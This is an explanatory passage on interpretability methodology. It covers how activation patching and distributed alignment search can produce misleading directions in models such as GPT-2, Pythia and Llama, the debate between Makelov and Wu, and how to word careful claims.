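Even if patching a gender direction transfers gender, leaves every control concept unchanged and outperforms every comparison direction, the patch may change the output by a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. The direction may also carry a concept that nobody tested, or work only on sentences like the ones in the experiment.

### A pathway that is normally unused

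Makelov and colleagues constructed a direction that passes the patching test although the model doesn't use it. In a two-dimensional version, the first coordinate is −1 for masculine sentences and 1 for feminine ones, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate is 0 for every sentence, but raising it would make "she" more likely. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, because the first doesn't affect later layers and the second is the same in every sentence.

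Now take the direction halfway between them, d = (0.71, 0.71), and patch from a feminine source (1, 0) into a masculine base (−1, 0):

1. The source extends 0.71 along d and the base −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41d, which is (1, 1).
2. The patched activation is (0, 1).
3. The later layers respond to the new value of the second coordinate, and "she" becomes more likely.

In a real feminine sentence the second coordinate is 0, so the model must get the gender from somewhere else. Makelov and colleagues show this with a small network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Without patching, the second value is 0, so the output is x and comes entirely from the third. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (0.71, 0.71, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), so the network outputs 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The success rate is 1, although the patch did not change the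 third value.

Control concepts may not catch this. Two sentences that differ only in tense have the same first coordinate and a second coordinate of 0, so patching along d between them changes nothing. Patching from a source that differs in both gender and tense transfers only the gender. The controls have nothing to detect because d, unlike an over-broad direction, carries no information beyond gender.

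### The case in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Anna". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a position direction in two places between these groups of heads: the residual stream after layer 8, and the hidden units of layer 8's MLP, which processes each token position separately. According to the earlier research, this MLP contributed little to the task.

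The source and base contained the same names in opposite order, so "Anna" was the right answer in both. Changing only the position signal should make the model avoid the wrong name and answer "Tom". The table shows how much of the preference for the right name each patch removed, with the share of answers that changed in brackets. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

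| What the patch replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| The ignored part alone | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

The MLP converts 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space can't affect anything downstream. Removing the part of the direction that lay in these dimensions cut its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Replacing the whole MLP activation even slightly strengthened the right answer. The corresponding changes were small in the residual stream, where the part removed was the part that the three main name-copying heads can't read.

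Other tests supported this conclusion. Activations for the two name orders differed more along the ignored part of the MLP direction than along the rest. Before the patch, the MLP's output contained little of the position signal that the later heads read, and afterwards it contained much more. When Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP random weights and added the change in its output to the real model, DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. The effect therefore depended more on the MLP's place in the model than on what it had learned. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because they tested on new names, objects and places, and on a new sentence template.

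### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction usually has an ignored part. They apply the removal test to the third hidden value of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test.

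That result depends on the length of the vector. If the vector is rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, it gives 5. But removing the ignored part of the suspicious direction and rescaling the rest leaves the same vector, so the suspicious direction passes too. In this network the test can't distinguish the two directions, whichever length the researcher uses. It is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where 768 dimensions remain after the removal.

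Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that the preference score can reach 50% without affecting behavior, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues still consider the effect large because they expect several components to contribute to the behavior, and three components like this one would together reverse the answer.

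In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, so that patching changed the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may encode only "return the source's answer" and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two groups' measurements largely agree, but the groups disagree about what to call the MLP direction. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. For a researcher who wants to know where GPT-2 normally carries the position signal, the −8% for the whole MLP matters more than what the direction is called. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two position signals that cancel out, but they think this is unlikely, partly because the random MLP also contained a working direction.

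### Unrelated directions in the residual stream

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because it is a bottleneck. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching results on these grounds and adds that its method doesn't choose subspaces for their effect on the output.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the problem also occurs in the residual stream. In Pythia-1b, they found a feature that made the verb plural when they changed the subject from masculine to feminine. English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. The search had combined a direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" with one that affects the verb. The model can normally use both directions for unrelated purposes, so the construction of Makelov and colleagues is a special case.

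The search used a slightly more flexible map than standard DAS does, and standard DAS had a weaker effect. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the two classes are far enough apart along one direction and another direction steers the output. Under stricter conditions, the result also holds for the rotations that standard DAS uses.

It is implausible that gender determines verb number, but the same search also produced a plausible result for addition. Standard DAS had failed to find a carry digit in Llama-3.1-8B, and the more flexible map appeared to find one. Yet deleting the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Later layers can compensate for a deletion, so this small drop alone doesn't prove that the model ignores those dimensions.

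Sutter and colleagues therefore also moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry separated along one direction, but the answer changed along the perpendicular direction. In ordinary subject–verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural inputs lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively.

A simpler warning sign is a direction whose effect exceeds that of a full-vector patch at the same site. In the linear formula, the effect of the whole activation is the sum of the effects of the direction and of everything at right angles to it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a direction can therefore exceed the full-vector patch only if the rest of the activation pushes the output the opposite way. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median score of DAS is two to three times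 that of the full-vector patch.

They trace most of this excess to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they trained DAS to match the source input's actual effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. A researcher should report the full-vector score beside the direction's, without clipping either, and shouldn't treat the excess as extra evidence for the concept.

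### Activations the model never produces

A patch can also create an activation that the model never produces. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that patching coordinates eventually leaves the region of natural activations for almost any shape; the exception is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

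The paper also measured how much activations altered by mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and a form of DAS differ from natural ones in practice. With all three methods, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

Such a difference is often harmless, for instance when it lies in directions that later layers ignore. It is a problem if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive, or if it changes behavior only in some contexts. In one constructed network, a patch changes the answer from B to A, as intended. But the patched network answers C when another input, which represents the context, exceeds 0.75. Without the patch, that input must exceed 1 to produce C. A researcher who ran the controls only at context values below 0.75 would miss this.

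The proposed remedy, the counterfactual latent loss, is an extra training term that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended concept values. In the Alpaca price-comparison task described earlier, a small weight on this term brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing patching accuracy. In a synthetic task, directions fitted with a version of the term also worked better on classes left out of the fitting. The paper recommends reporting how much patched activations differ from natural ones and repeating the test in several contexts. It doesn't offer a general way to tell which differences are harmful, and it warns that a smaller difference lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

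In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural activations reveals when an intervention succeeds through the wrong mechanism. They added hidden pathways to four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. The researchers switched the pathways off to find which successes depended on them, then scored how well distance measures separated those successes from genuine ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two common measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on gender, so the successes that used a hidden pathway tended to look more natural than the genuine ones.

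A test further downstream did better. Liu and Chen repeated each patched run while keeping every later neuron within the range it takes on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their natural range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when just the combination of neuron values was unnatural.

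When DAS trained with added pathways of the detectable kind present, 81 to 100% of its successes on gender relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on neurons outside their natural range. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that normally carry grammatical number, about 30% of its remaining successes relied on such neurons. Reliance on unused pathways may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but this check can't detect pathways whose neurons stay within their natural ranges.

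### The control nobody ran

Low control scores rule out only the concepts that the researcher tested. Suppose a researcher computes a gender direction from short biographies, as the difference between the class means. Three quarters of the women are nurses and the rest engineers, while for the men it is the other way round. The researcher requires at least 0.70 on gender and at most 0.10 on each control. The invented scores are:

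| Concept | Success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (target) | 0.78 | Pass |
| Political side | 0.00 | Pass |
| Number | 0.01 | Pass |
| Tense | 0.00 | Pass |
| Formality | 0.01 | Pass |
| Color | 0.01 | Pass |
| Profession | 0.19 | Fail |

Without the last row, the direction looks precise. It passes the other five controls because the biographies happen to be balanced for those concepts, but profession is correlated with gender. To show that the direction also affects profession, the researcher has to patch between "The nurse works in a" and "The engineer works in a" and compare "hospital" with "factory" as the next word.

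More controls of the same kind would help little. Even if the five were a random sample of all possible concepts, passing all five would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 45%. Concepts that differ between the feminine and masculine fitting data would be more useful to test. Ordinary text can also suggest controls. Makelov and colleagues took passages from a large collection of web pages and read those with the highest and lowest values along their direction. If the highest values for a supposed gender direction came from passages about hospitals, profession would be an obvious next control.

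### Other phrasings, languages and datasets

A direction may also pass every test on one set of prompts and fail on another, as Roger's gender method did when he moved from handwritten sentences to web text. Makelov and colleagues also found, on a small scale, that directions they fitted to sentences with only two names and one template did much better on those sentences than on others.

Quirke studied how far evidence from one prompt applies to another. He selected attention heads whose removal damaged performance on a task such as time arithmetic or comparing numbers. In eight cases, restoring the original activations at the prompt's tokens repaired at least 82% of the damage, but none of the eight transferred the requested computation to a different prompt.

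A vector's effect can depend on the prompt's wording. One vector raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. Success with one phrasing therefore doesn't show that a vector works with every phrasing, nor does failure show that the representation is absent.

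A concept can cover different things in different languages. An English gender direction usually comes from sentences about people, while French also assigns a gender to the nouns for objects such as tables and books. A direction that changes "he" to "she" might not change the article before a French noun. The researcher has to repeat both the target test and the control tests on the new data, because a direction that still affects gender in that data can also affect other concepts.

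### Wording the claim

Quirke concludes that a claim about a component should name the exact evidence behind it. For the direction in the biography example, a careful claim might read as follows, with further invented figures:

> In GPT-J, we patched one direction at layer 7, at the last token of the subject. On 300 new English gender pairs from 11 templates, the success rate was 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the full-vector patch. For the control concepts, the direction's success rate was 0.00 for political side and tense, 0.01 for number, formality and color, and 0.19 for profession, which exceeds our margin of 0.10. The highest score among 320 directions fitted to scrambled labels was 0.41. We fitted the direction to English biographies and did not test other languages.

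This wording makes clear that the direction also carries profession, and which concepts and texts remain untested. The claim is limited to the effect of patching along the direction. Showing that GPT-J normally uses the direction to represent gender would need evidence of the kind Makelov and colleagues collected for the residual stream, such as which components write to the direction and which later heads read from it.
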